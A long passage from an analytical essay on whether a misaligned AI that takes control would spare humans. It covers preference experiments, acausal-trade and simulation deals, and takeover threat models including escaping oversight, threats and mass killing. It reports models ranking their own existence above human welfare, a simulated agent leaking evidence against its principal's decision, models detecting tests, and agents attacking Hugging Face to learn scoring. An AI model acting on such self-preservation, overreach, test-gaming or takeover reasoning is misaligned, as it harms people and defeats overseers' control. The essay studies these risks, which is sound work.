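Claude Sonnet 4 looks the kindest, but it avoided damaging furniture almost as often as it avoided harming people. Its score may therefore reflect a general aversion to anything described as harmful, more than concern for people. GPT-4o gives clearer evidence of concern for people, because it pursued its goal nearly every time when only objects were at risk but took the safe option in 44% of cases when people were.

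All the models also became more careful as the harmful option affected more people. Their judgements of how harmful an option was agreed with those of human raters, but they often chose the harmful option anyway. A prompt that stressed the importance of the goal cut some models' safety scores by more than ten percentage points. These results suggest that most of the models gave human welfare some weight, though often too little to outweigh ordinary business goals.

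### Whether models have settled preferences

It makes sense to ask how much weight an AI gives to humans only if its preferences are fairly stable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these so that the probability of preferring x to y was

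P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x's average is one point higher than y's and each variance is a half, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest preferred A to B and B to C but C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. They also report cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being.

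Neither result contradicts Christiano. A consistent ranking can include thousands of things that a model cares about a little, and a model that ranks itself above people can still give them some weight. Most people also rank their own lives above a stranger's. The model's preference for itself is worrying, though, because it shows that training a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't guarantee that it puts humans first.

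Answers to questionnaires matter only if models act on them. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this in a single open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths, and made the model either do the harm or lose the goal. They had separately asked it which goals would be worse to lose and which harms were more severe, and used its answers to give each one a score. A simple formula predicted its choices moderately well:

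tendency to choose harm ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm).

The fit explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that were not used in the fitting. The model was therefore making something like a trade, in which a sufficiently important goal could make up for a more severe harm. When it had to act as well as answer, it took the harmful action nearly every time in 135 of the 252 conflicts and almost never in 62. Its actions also matched the answers it had just given. It carried out the harm about 98% of the time after choosing it in its answer, and about 3% of the time after refusing it.

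The results depended heavily on how the researchers presented a conflict. When they put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional stories, the model chose harm in 48% of its replies if it described its next step in a sentence, and in 74% if it had to issue a command to a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, where it had to find the relevant facts itself, it chose harm in 2.8% of runs. That figure is low partly because the model never reached a decision in 84% of those runs. When it did decide, it chose harm about one time in six.

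A model doesn't give human welfare a single fixed weight if its willingness to hurt people can vary from 3% to 74% with the format of the test. This fits Christiano's picture of messy preferences, and it makes it hard to predict what would remain once a more capable AI had made its preferences consistent.

### From present systems to a superintelligence

Newer models show both concern and carelessness. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it describes other failures in simulations. In one simulation, a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself from his investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him in one run, and in another it warned the investors after he had told it to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which a model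 called Atlas warned a fictional chief executive about a plan, told him it respected his decision to go ahead, and then helped a junior employee leak the evidence.

Atlas appears to have acted for ethical reasons, which shows that an AI can care about people without obeying them. An AI that cared about humans might still take control from them if it thought it knew better. So if an AI cared about humans a little, loss of control could be less deadly without being any less likely.

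The attack on Hugging Face happened outside the test the agents were meant to be taking, so it is better evidence of what AI systems will do to real organisations than a simulation is. METR found in August 2026 that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Any concern they had for the company wasn't enough to stop them. Nobody's life was at stake, so the attack doesn't show how much weight they would have given to one.

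All this evidence comes from systems with few options. A model choosing between two buttons can't build a facsimile of humanity, and it may behave well only because it has no option it would like better. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about AI systems that seem humane in training. A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated this suspicion in more than half of its runs, and the researchers caution that models that didn't state it may not have believed the scenario was real either.

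None of the experiments gave a model time to reflect on its goals and rewrite them, so they can't test Habryka's prediction that kindness wouldn't survive that process. They do make complete indifference less likely in AI systems built roughly as they are today, because most of the models tested treated harm to people as a reason against acting. Whether that concern lasts will depend partly on future training. Christiano himself says an AI would eventually lose it if developers spent long enough rewarding the system for tasks in which concern for people got in the way.

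## Whether anyone could pay an AI to keep humans alive

An AI that gave human welfare no weight might still keep people alive if someone paid it to. The payment could be small, since sparing humans would probably use less than a billionth of the resources a patient AI could eventually reach. Greenblatt's optimism depends more on such payments than on AI kindness. Whether this would work depends on who would pay and whether the AI would have reason to expect payment.

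### What people could sell

People might try to earn their keep by trading with AI. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. This is the law of comparative advantage. In his essay on sunlight, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours of labour and 15 buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 + 8 = 26 hours and Sylvania needs 30 + 20 = 50.

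Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both have what they wanted, but Freedonia has worked only 16 + 9 = 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. A hot dog takes Freedonia as long to make as 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as 1.5 buns, so both gain at a price of two buns per hot dog.

The example assumes that the Sylvanians keep living on their own land whatever Freedonia does, so it doesn't support the conclusion some people draw, that a superintelligence would always have a reason to trade with humans. Freedonia gains one hour from the trade, so if seizing Sylvania's farms would save it two hours, it would do better to seize them. Yudkowsky's historical case is the European settlement of America, where Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than Native Americans' land.

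Workers also need upkeep. Suppose a horse eats $10 of hay a day and does $30 worth of hauling, until somebody invents a lorry that does the same work for $6. Nobody will now pay more than $6 for the horse's work, so its owner loses $4 a day by feeding it. People would still hire the horse at some price, as Ricardo's law implies, but that price doesn't cover the hay.

An AI would therefore keep people for their work only if they produced more with their share of land and sunlight than its machines could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did. He compares the idea to trying to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might pay that much for a cookie if he had to, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

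People often make the same point by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks ants would be worth trading with. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or agree to leave the house. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might be enough to hire it. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could clear up the crumbs in a small cafeteria, probably for less than a human cleaner would charge. Nobody can get this work out of ants by force. In her view, the only reason humans don't buy it is that they can't tell ants what they want or strike a bargain with them. AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle to trading with humans.

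One reader answered that trade with ants would require not only communication but also that nobody could build a machine to do the same work with fewer resources, or breed ants that demanded less. Another pointed out that people bred wolves into dogs rather than bargaining with them. The Syrian wild ass, which was harder to manage than the horse, is now extinct.

Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, but she doubts that this has to happen as soon as they become powerful. She has a point, since an AI with few robots might need human workers for years after taking over. But those workers would lose that protection as the AI built more robots, and they would have little reason to trust a promise to look after them later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, on their book's website, that nobody could punish a superintelligence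 for breaking its word.

Being useful to an AI also has dangers. Beekeepers feed their bees and move them to new flowers, but they also take the honey and kill uncooperative queens. An AI that needed human labour might find it easier to threaten people than to pay them.

### Aliens as customers

Soares thinks an AI spreading through the universe might meet aliens who would pay for humans. He suggests that the AI might scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case a buyer turned up. Kind aliens could then revive the people and give them somewhere to live.

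The AI would probably have to wait a long time for aliens to pay it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise aliens would already have conquered Earth. Even if they and the AI spread towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years. Storing records for that long would be much easier than keeping a population alive, and the AI could also store human DNA and grow new people when a customer appeared. It would have a reason to spare the people alive today only if it expected aliens to pay extra for an unbroken line of living humans and to be able to verify that the line was unbroken.

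If the AI saw only a 1% chance of meeting a buyer, the buyer would have to offer 100 times what the AI gave up by preserving a living Earth or digital copies of people. On Greenblatt's figures, that offer would be up to a ten-millionth of the AI's resources for a living Earth, but only a ten-billionth for the copies. Many offers would be enough for the AI to preserve the copies but not to keep anyone alive.

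The reader of the Redwood Research notes who doubted that an AI would care even a little about people put the chance that aliens would give it a reason to spare humans at 5% to 10%. The reader gave only 1% to the AI's own preferences and 1% to payment by humans elsewhere. This reader thinks the aliens would need more than ordinary kindness, because they would have to mind humanity's absence so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. Greenblatt thinks even a tiny fraction of civilisations could pay enough if they spent a reasonable share of their resources on it. But an AI can sell people only to aliens it meets, so if caring civilisations are rare, it has less reason to keep anything for them.

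Aliens who bought human minds might want them for purposes of their own, so Soares expects such a sale to lead to something strange rather than something nice. Even if the aliens were kind, an AI that knew they would pay to protect humans could threaten to hurt humans unless they paid more. Greenblatt mentions threats as one reason an AI might deliberately harm people, and thinks the results would probably be worse than death.

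### Rewards from outside a simulation

An AI that has just taken over the world may not be able to tell whether its world is real. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could use this uncertainty to protect themselves, and Bostrom later discussed a version called "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's version is the most detailed.

Suppose in some possible futures humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, spreads across many galaxies, and then simulates a large number of worlds like ours, in which people are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does next.

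To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite itself so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.

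An AI that takes over the real world has to consider that it might be taking this test. Let p be the probability that it is. By sparing humans it gains ten planets if it is in the simulation and gives up one planet if it isn't, so it should spare them when

10p > 1 − p,

which is true whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. It can go on to conquer the rest of the universe afterwards. By the time it is sure that its world is real, it has already bound itself to leave humans alone. If delay costs it much more than a planet, Matolcsi would have the simulators increase the reward to match.

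The plan works only for small requests. Soares argued in 2022 against a version in which the AI gives humans half the universe and they use 1% of the universe to reward simulated copies of the AI. An AI that accepted would get 0.51 of a universe's worth of what it wanted, while one that refused would get a whole universe's worth. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) similarly points out that an AI with insatiable goals might act as if its world were real even if it thought this unlikely, because far more would be at stake if it were real. Both objections are right when the AI has to give up a large part of the universe, but they are weak when it has to give up one planet and could win ten.

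Soares also expected an AI to recognise reality by the amount of computing power it could use. He is probably right about the simulations he had in mind, which were ones that people might run during training. A civilisation with galaxies of computers could much more easily fool an AI that hadn't yet built any large computers of its own.

It is harder to say who else might run simulations. One commenter suggested that an AI that had conquered the universe could also run them, with no reward for sparing humans, so that its younger self would be less likely to fall for the offer. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards, not the simulations. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to offer more than people who were willing to give up several planets to save one Earth. Soares asked why simulators should reward kindness to humans rather than, say, filling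 the universe with tiny corkscrews. But a reward for corkscrews would hardly affect whether an AI spared humans, because it could make nearly as many and still leave Earth alone. The offers that could change its decision to spare them would come from simulators who wanted humans dead or suffering.

Another commenter doubted that anyone alive now can bind people in the distant future, and compared the attempt to a child vowing to spend all his future earnings on comic books and action figures, a vow he will ignore when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The AI also doesn't need to be certain of its reward. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that the simulators would pay, it should still spare humans whenever p was above 1/6, or about 17%.

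*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a version that relies on fear. AI systems would learn to believe that the world is a simulation run for humanity's sake, and that harming humans makes its operators more likely to shut the simulation down. The stronger this belief, the stronger the deterrent, so it could fail if the AI became clever enough to stop believing. In Matolcsi's proposal, the AI binds itself before it becomes that clever. He also avoids threats, partly because he thinks it is wrong to create a mind and then make it worse off than if it had never existed. He applies the same principle to any conscious people in the simulations, who would need an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had lived.

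### Payment from worlds the AI can never visit

Soares and another critic of Matolcsi's plan thought the simulations were a distraction. In their view, the underlying deal is an acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that can't affect one another. Humanity might keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. Humans who kept control could build some of what the AIs that took over in other branches want, provided those AIs are the kind that would spare their humans.

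Let q be the share of branches in which humanity succeeds, c the share of its universe that an AI gives up by sparing people, and R the share that the survivors spend on the AI's goals. The AI gains from the trade if

qR > (1 − q)c.

The table takes c to be a billionth, which is roughly what an AI would lose through a delay of five years.

| Share of branches in which humanity succeeds | Smallest share of their universe that survivors must pay |
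|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 billionths |
| 1 in 100 | 1 ten-millionth |
| 1 in a million | 1 thousandth |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 times everything they have |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | About 40 trillion times everything they have |

Soares first objects to people who expect an AI to be generous because it understands this kind of reasoning. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind $1,000 in an open one. You do better to leave the $1,000 as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if the predictor always fills the closed box, you should take both. People who build an AI without being able to tell how it will treat them are like the predictor that always fills the box, because they have already given the AI everything and it gains nothing by being nice to them afterwards.

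This is a good reason not to count on gratitude, but it doesn't rule out payment by survivors in other branches. Soares argues, however, that there may be too few of them. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success needn't expect it to succeed in 20% of branches. The uncertainty may be about whether the problem is too hard for people like us, and if it is, nearly all the branches containing the same people fail. If success required 75 coin flips to come out the right way, only one branch in 2⁷⁵ would survive, and the survivors couldn't buy a single star for everyone else even with everything they had.

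Matolcsi thinks nobody who works on AI safety can consistently believe that chance changes the outcome in at most one branch in 2⁷⁵. Whether a particular researcher was born, rather than a less talented sibling, depended on tiny chance events. If chance has so little effect on the outcome, that researcher's whole career can't have more. Another participant suggested that if one such career lowers the risk by even 1 in 10 billion, at least that share of branches should turn out well.

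The argument is a good objection to the figure of 2⁷⁵, but the table shows that a share of 1 in 10 billion would still be far too small unless sparing people delayed the AI by only about a day. In that case, survivors would need to pay half a percent of their universe. The true share may be much higher, particularly if it includes branches that split off from ours long ago. Soares accepts that going back 50 years would make a big difference, since many of the people would be different. But he expects survivors in such distant branches to have vast numbers of other lost worlds to rescue, and less reason to choose ours.

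Survivors might also prefer to spend their resources on themselves. Soares guesses that one big universe full of flourishing people is more than twice as good as two small ones, so survivors would lose by the trade. Matolcsi replies that not everybody has to agree. If humanity succeeds in one branch in ten, a small minority could provide the nine billionths on its own, and he says he would contribute.

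The survivors would also have to know what to offer the AI, because one AI may want paperclips and another may want gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggests that they could simulate the building of many AI systems, see what those systems tend to want, and divide the payment accordingly. Soares adds that humans would face competing bids. For example, an AI that wanted staples could offer to make paperclips in its own branch in return for staples in this one.

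Instead of paying the AI, generous survivors might simulate the people it had killed and let them live on in the survivors' own world. Soares thinks this might be simpler than working out what to offer the AI. It would save people only in the sense that restoring them from a brain scan would, and it would give the AI no reason to keep anyone here alive.

After privately discussing a possible bet with Matolcsi, Soares conceded part of the argument. He agreed that he had been wrong to think survivors would waste most of their payments on imaginary AI systems because they couldn't tell which ones had really existed. He also accepted that more than a vanishingly small share of aliens might help humans because of such an agreement. He still thought it more useful to imagine a sale to nearby aliens, whose wishes might have little to do with what people want, and he advised people to expect "oblivion"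 after an intelligence explosion.

Greenblatt also includes a looser form of cooperation, in which an AI treats its own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose. If it spares the weak, it may expect those minds to be considerate towards its own goals, even though it has no agreement with them. This requires no simulations and no particular party to reward the AI. However, the AI has to believe that enough of those minds control something it wants. It also has to accept this way of reasoning, which an AI that considers only what its actions cause would not do.

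Distant parties could make threats as well as offers. One commenter on Matolcsi's plan called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and advised him to promise only to think the plan over carefully later. Some other civilisation might want terrible things done to human minds, and could pay an AI to do them. Soares expects a sophisticated AI to ignore threats, since giving in would invite more, but that would not protect people from someone who paid the AI to hurt them.

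## Whether taking control would itself kill most people

An AI that already held all power would give up very little by sparing humans, so a slight wish to keep them alive, or the hope of payment for doing so, might be enough. An AI still trying to seize power could lose far more by sparing them. Suppose it values human survival at a millionth of what total control is worth to it, and killing everyone would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 91%. The extra percentage point is worth 10,000 times as much to it as human survival, so it would kill everyone. Greenblatt allows in the Redwood Research notes that an AI might avoid most deaths during a takeover if human survival were one of its main aims.

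By the same reasoning, if killing people would make an AI more likely to fail, it would spare them until it had won, even if it had no regard for them.

### Killing to win

Early on, humans could stop an AI by cutting the power to its data centres or bombing them, so it might kill the people able to do this. Christiano suggests in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* that a weak AI may also threaten people to make them back down, and carry the threats out. It wouldn't need to kill anyone if everybody believed its threats, but a government that has never seen an AI carry one out may not believe them, which gives the AI a reason to carry one out.

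In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that if an AI could kill most of a country's citizens, the country's leaders would have to treat the AI like a nuclear power and might not dare to destroy its data centres. Patel objected that governments would surely rather lose most of their people than lose all power to an AI. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. If he is right, a threat to kill most people could lead to surrender with few deaths.

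Humans might not be able to deter an AI in the same way. Developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems, so Shulman doubts that they would care much about any one copy. AI systems might accept a war that destroyed nearly all of them if a few survived with the equipment to rebuild. That equipment would be enormous with present technology, so the danger is mainly from AI systems that have already invented better technology.

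Soares raised another reason an AI might kill people, which is that they might build a second superintelligence. Shulman answered that the AI could guard them instead, using few resources. Another participant pointed out that it could simply confiscate the computer chips.

An AI that already ran the world's industry could easily guard everyone. But an AI with only a single one-gigawatt data centre might find it easier to kill people, because if the guards used 100 watts per person, they would need 800 times its entire power supply.

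Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely cause is a war between AI systems. An AI at war might seize the land and fuel that people depend on, or attack the people who keep a rival's power stations running, even if it were indifferent to whether humans survive.

One participant in the discussion under Soares's post expects rival AI systems to cooperate at least in disempowering humans, much as European colonial powers gained from conquest while fighting one another. The comparison also suggests that fighting between AI systems could harm people, because the colonial powers fought many of their wars on other peoples' land.

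### Weak systems and failed attempts

Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would have more trouble ensuring success without killing them. Similarly, a lone police officer may have to shoot an armed man whom ten officers could often arrest without firing a shot. If the AI seized most power but not all, it might keep killing afterwards because the survivors could still threaten its position.

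Unsuccessful attempts could also kill people. Greenblatt points out that if many different rogue systems exist, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. For example, if three attempts failed before one succeeded, and each failure killed 5% of the people still alive, about 14% of humanity would be dead before the successful takeover began. Considering only how a superintelligence would treat people it had already defeated leaves out these deaths.

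### What an AI would lose by killing people

AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND Corporation study, concludes that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The online essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that automating the economy first is the hard part of killing humanity, because AI systems wouldn't want to inherit an economy that had stopped working.

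An AI therefore has a reason to wait for robots, and waiting may also make violence unnecessary. In one of Shulman's scenarios, AI systems secretly escape human oversight but keep working normally and help people build automated factories and armies. The takeover comes when the army disobeys an order, and nobody has to die at that moment.

Some AI systems might try to take control early, because people could otherwise discover them or replace them with newer models that have other goals. An AI that did this would be weak enough to need violence, but it would depend too much on human workers to kill everyone. One that waited longer could kill everyone but might not need to. The risk of extinction during a takeover is probably greatest between these two points, when robots can already do the essential work but people can still seriously damage the AI.

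An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI thinks ahead. Levin points out that when current systems defy humans, they have often begun acting something like a delusional or malicious character. He thinks a rogue superintelligence might turn on humanity even if it would lose a lot and put itself at great risk by doing so.

An AI might also need human allies. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire, in which most of the fighters were local people who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. An AI could offer technology to a government that had fallen behind its rivals, but a reputation for massacres would make allies harder to recruit. Greenblatt mentions this as a reason for an AI to kill fewer people, but only for a transitional period. The Spaniards' allies gradually lost their freedom too. An AI that needed people alive might still fail to keep them alive.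 The Spanish wanted native labour, but most of the native population of central Mexico died within a century, largely from diseases that nobody had spread on purpose.

### Settling without a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so both could usually do better by agreeing to the likely result in advance. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

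Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war against humans, and let a and h be the shares of everything in dispute that the AI and the humans would lose by fighting. The AI is better off accepting any share above p − a than fighting, and humans are better off letting it have any share below p + h. If p is 60% and each side would lose 10%, both prefer peace as long as the AI gets between 50% and 70%.

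The sides may disagree about p, the AI's chance of winning. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. If humans put p at 60% but the AI puts it at 90%, the AI will demand at least 80% and humans will offer at most 70%. The AI could demonstrate its strength, but a harmless demonstration might not convince anyone and might reveal a method the AI was relying on.

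A settlement can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute. Humans who fight now can expect 70% − 10% = 60%. If they wait, the AI will insist on at least 90% − 10% = 80% next year, leaving them at most 20%. Even if the AI makes a generous offer today, humans have a reason to attack unless it can bind itself to keep its word. If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to attack first. A war that humans started and neither side wanted could therefore cause mass death.

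Even an agreement to limit a war might be hard to reach. Two countries may spare each other's cities because each has cities of its own, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. Goldstein suggests giving them some territory to make it easier for both sides to settle on the same rules. He also proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. The cap addresses the most serious of these problems, but humans who could enforce it would still have a good deal of control.

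Goldstein leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing by going to war. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose only 0.1% of the prize by fighting, it would let humans keep at most 0.2%. That share of the reachable universe would be ample, but 0.2% of the Earth's land is an area about the size of Italy, which could not feed eight billion people.

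### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND team asked whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could do it, leaving aside whether any AI would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and scattered to wipe out. They tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining three possible routes to extinction.

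| Route | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pandemics | Cannot rule out extinction | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A real extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help cause it | Hiding production on an industrial scale |

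Most of the difficulty in killing all of humanity is in killing the last survivors. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The RAND study also warns that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

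According to RAND, an AI taking any of these routes would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding its actions, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks an AI that didn't meet all four conditions would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that did, perhaps by accident.

The study concludes that extinction by these routes isn't plausible unless somebody intends it. That conclusion doesn't cover the industrial expansion that worries Greenblatt, which could make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone wanting people dead.

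The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would use only these three methods. It also argues that an AI would need to kill far fewer people to gain control than to cause extinction. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population, not counting those killed in earlier fighting. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

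One reader correctly replied that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction, but the objection still limits what RAND's findings imply. They are decent evidence that a takeover using methods people already understand would leave survivors, but much weaker evidence about whether those survivors would be safe. In the Netherlands, the German occupiers went on to murder more than 100,000 Jews, over 80 times as many people as had died in the bombing of Rotterdam.

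### Saving lives if control is lost

Some precautions could reduce deaths even if they didn't prevent a takeover. Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, all of which would be useful even if no AI rebelled. Pandemic defences could save millions of lives if a weak AI tried to take over and failed.

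A sealed refuge for 10,000 people would protect about one person in 800,000, so it would hardly change the expected number of deaths. But if RAND is right that isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction by disease, a few such refuges could determine whether humanity survived.

Credible agreements might prevent some of the fighting. An AI has less reason to risk a takeover if it expects people to give it part of what it wants, but it has little reason to trust a promise from a company that can delete it at any time. If the AI later becomes stronger than people, they have to rely on its promise instead. An agreement made while both sides can still hurt each other is most useful if it also slows the growth of the AI's power.

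Levin doubts that defences would limit the damage for long against a hostile superintelligence. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He thinks human defences would either stop the AI early or collapse and leave nothing to prevent extermination. He also expects people to fight desperately if an AI's industry began to destroy their habitat, which would give the AI a reason to kill them all.

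Shulman's guards are a partial answer, since an AI that had won could use them to keep survivors harmless without killing them. But he doesn't think people could hold out against it. An AI that controlled a territory could watch everyone through cameras and microphones and find anybody in hiding. Shelters and stockpiles would therefore help most against weak systems, failed takeover attempts and wars in which no AI was hunting for survivors. A refuge with five years of food might outlast a pandemic, but a superintelligence that wanted its occupants dead could find it or wait for the food to run out.

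## How much worse extinction is than survival without control

A refuge that saves lives during a takeover but doesn't prevent it is worth only as much as the lives people would lead afterwards. We can't work out that value from forecasts. Two people may both expect half of humanity to live on under AI rule, but one may think this would be half as bad as extinction and the other may think it would be almost as bad.

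### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes, according to whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity. Technological maturity means productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The last column below applies his classes to AI.

| Class | What happens | A possible case |
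|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A weak AI kills everyone, then breaks down because nobody maintains its power supply |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | An AI regime blocks all further research for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of its potential, and nobody can put this right | A superintelligence fills the galaxies with something worthless |
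| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | People flourish for centuries under aligned AI, then hand power to systems that fail them |

Bostrom's "humanity" could include AI, so a superintelligence that killed every human and then colonised the galaxies would not count as human extinction in his sense. If it did nothing worthwhile with the galaxies, the outcome would be a flawed realisation, whether it had killed everyone or kept people on a reserve. One of his own examples of a flawed realisation is a future in which machines that aren't conscious have replaced biological minds.

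The gradual route could lead to what Bostrom calls ephemeral realisation, in which things start well and then get worse. He mentions harmful competition within a large population of machine intelligences as one cause, which is close to what Mowshowitz fears.

Whether a comfortable reserve counts as a flawed realisation is a value judgement, as Bostrom accepts. Nearly everyone would agree that the term fits a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem while advanced technology went unused. If the people are healthy and content, the answer depends on how much better the alternative would have been and whether the AI systems' own projects have any value.

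### Scoring the reserve

The table scores outcomes on four views of what makes a future good, with extinction set at 0 and a good future under human control at 100. In the reserve scenario, people live comfortably with a billionth of the cosmic endowment, and the rest goes to something worthless. The reserve's first two scores come from formulas, and the last two are only illustrations.

| What makes a future good | Humans in control | Comfortable reserve | Extinction |
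|---|---|---|---|
| Total value, in proportion to resources used well | 100 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| Total value, with steeply diminishing returns | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| The continuation of humanity's shared projects | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| How well people already alive fare | 100 | 90 | 0 |

The first view is roughly the one Bostrom used in 2013. He assumed that a good life adds the same value whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. He also assumed that two such lives are worth twice as much as one. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Bostrom also gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of human life for the reachable universe, or about 10³² lives of a century each.

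People confined to Earth could still live the first 10¹⁶ lives. Someone who doubts humanity will ever leave the planet could therefore count lives as Bostrom does and still score a lasting reserve near 100. The score is close to zero only if humanity's loss includes the galaxies it could have settled.

A billionth is also a generous share for people to keep. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at 4 billion, so a billionth would be four galaxies. The earlier estimates of about a billionth were of what an AI would lose by sparing people, mostly through delay, and it could lose that much while leaving them only one planet.

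On the second view, extra resources count for less and less. When trillions of people are already living well, another trillion living similar lives may seem to add little. The score of 13 is based on value growing with resources to the power of 0.1, so ten times the resources would raise value by only about a quarter. The calculation is 100 × (10⁻⁹)^0.1 ≈ 13.

The reserve scores even this high only if returns diminish very steeply. If value grew with the square root of resources, the reserve would score 0.003. One model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74. Bostrom applies this curve to years of life, and there is no particular reason to think it holds for galaxies, but if it did, the reserve would score 0.00002.

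It's also unclear why returns should diminish when resources support new people instead of making the same people richer. A tenth car does little for its owner, but a child in the trillionth family can enjoy her life as much as a child in the first. People who hold the second view have to believe that her life adds less to the world because so many others are already happy.

The third view comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes. Adams bases ethics on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. People on a reserve could carry on with much of this, such as writing poems and raising families, though a physicist might lose heart if a superintelligence already had all the answers. A score of 50 is a guess, and someone who cares most about steering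 the project would choose a lower one.

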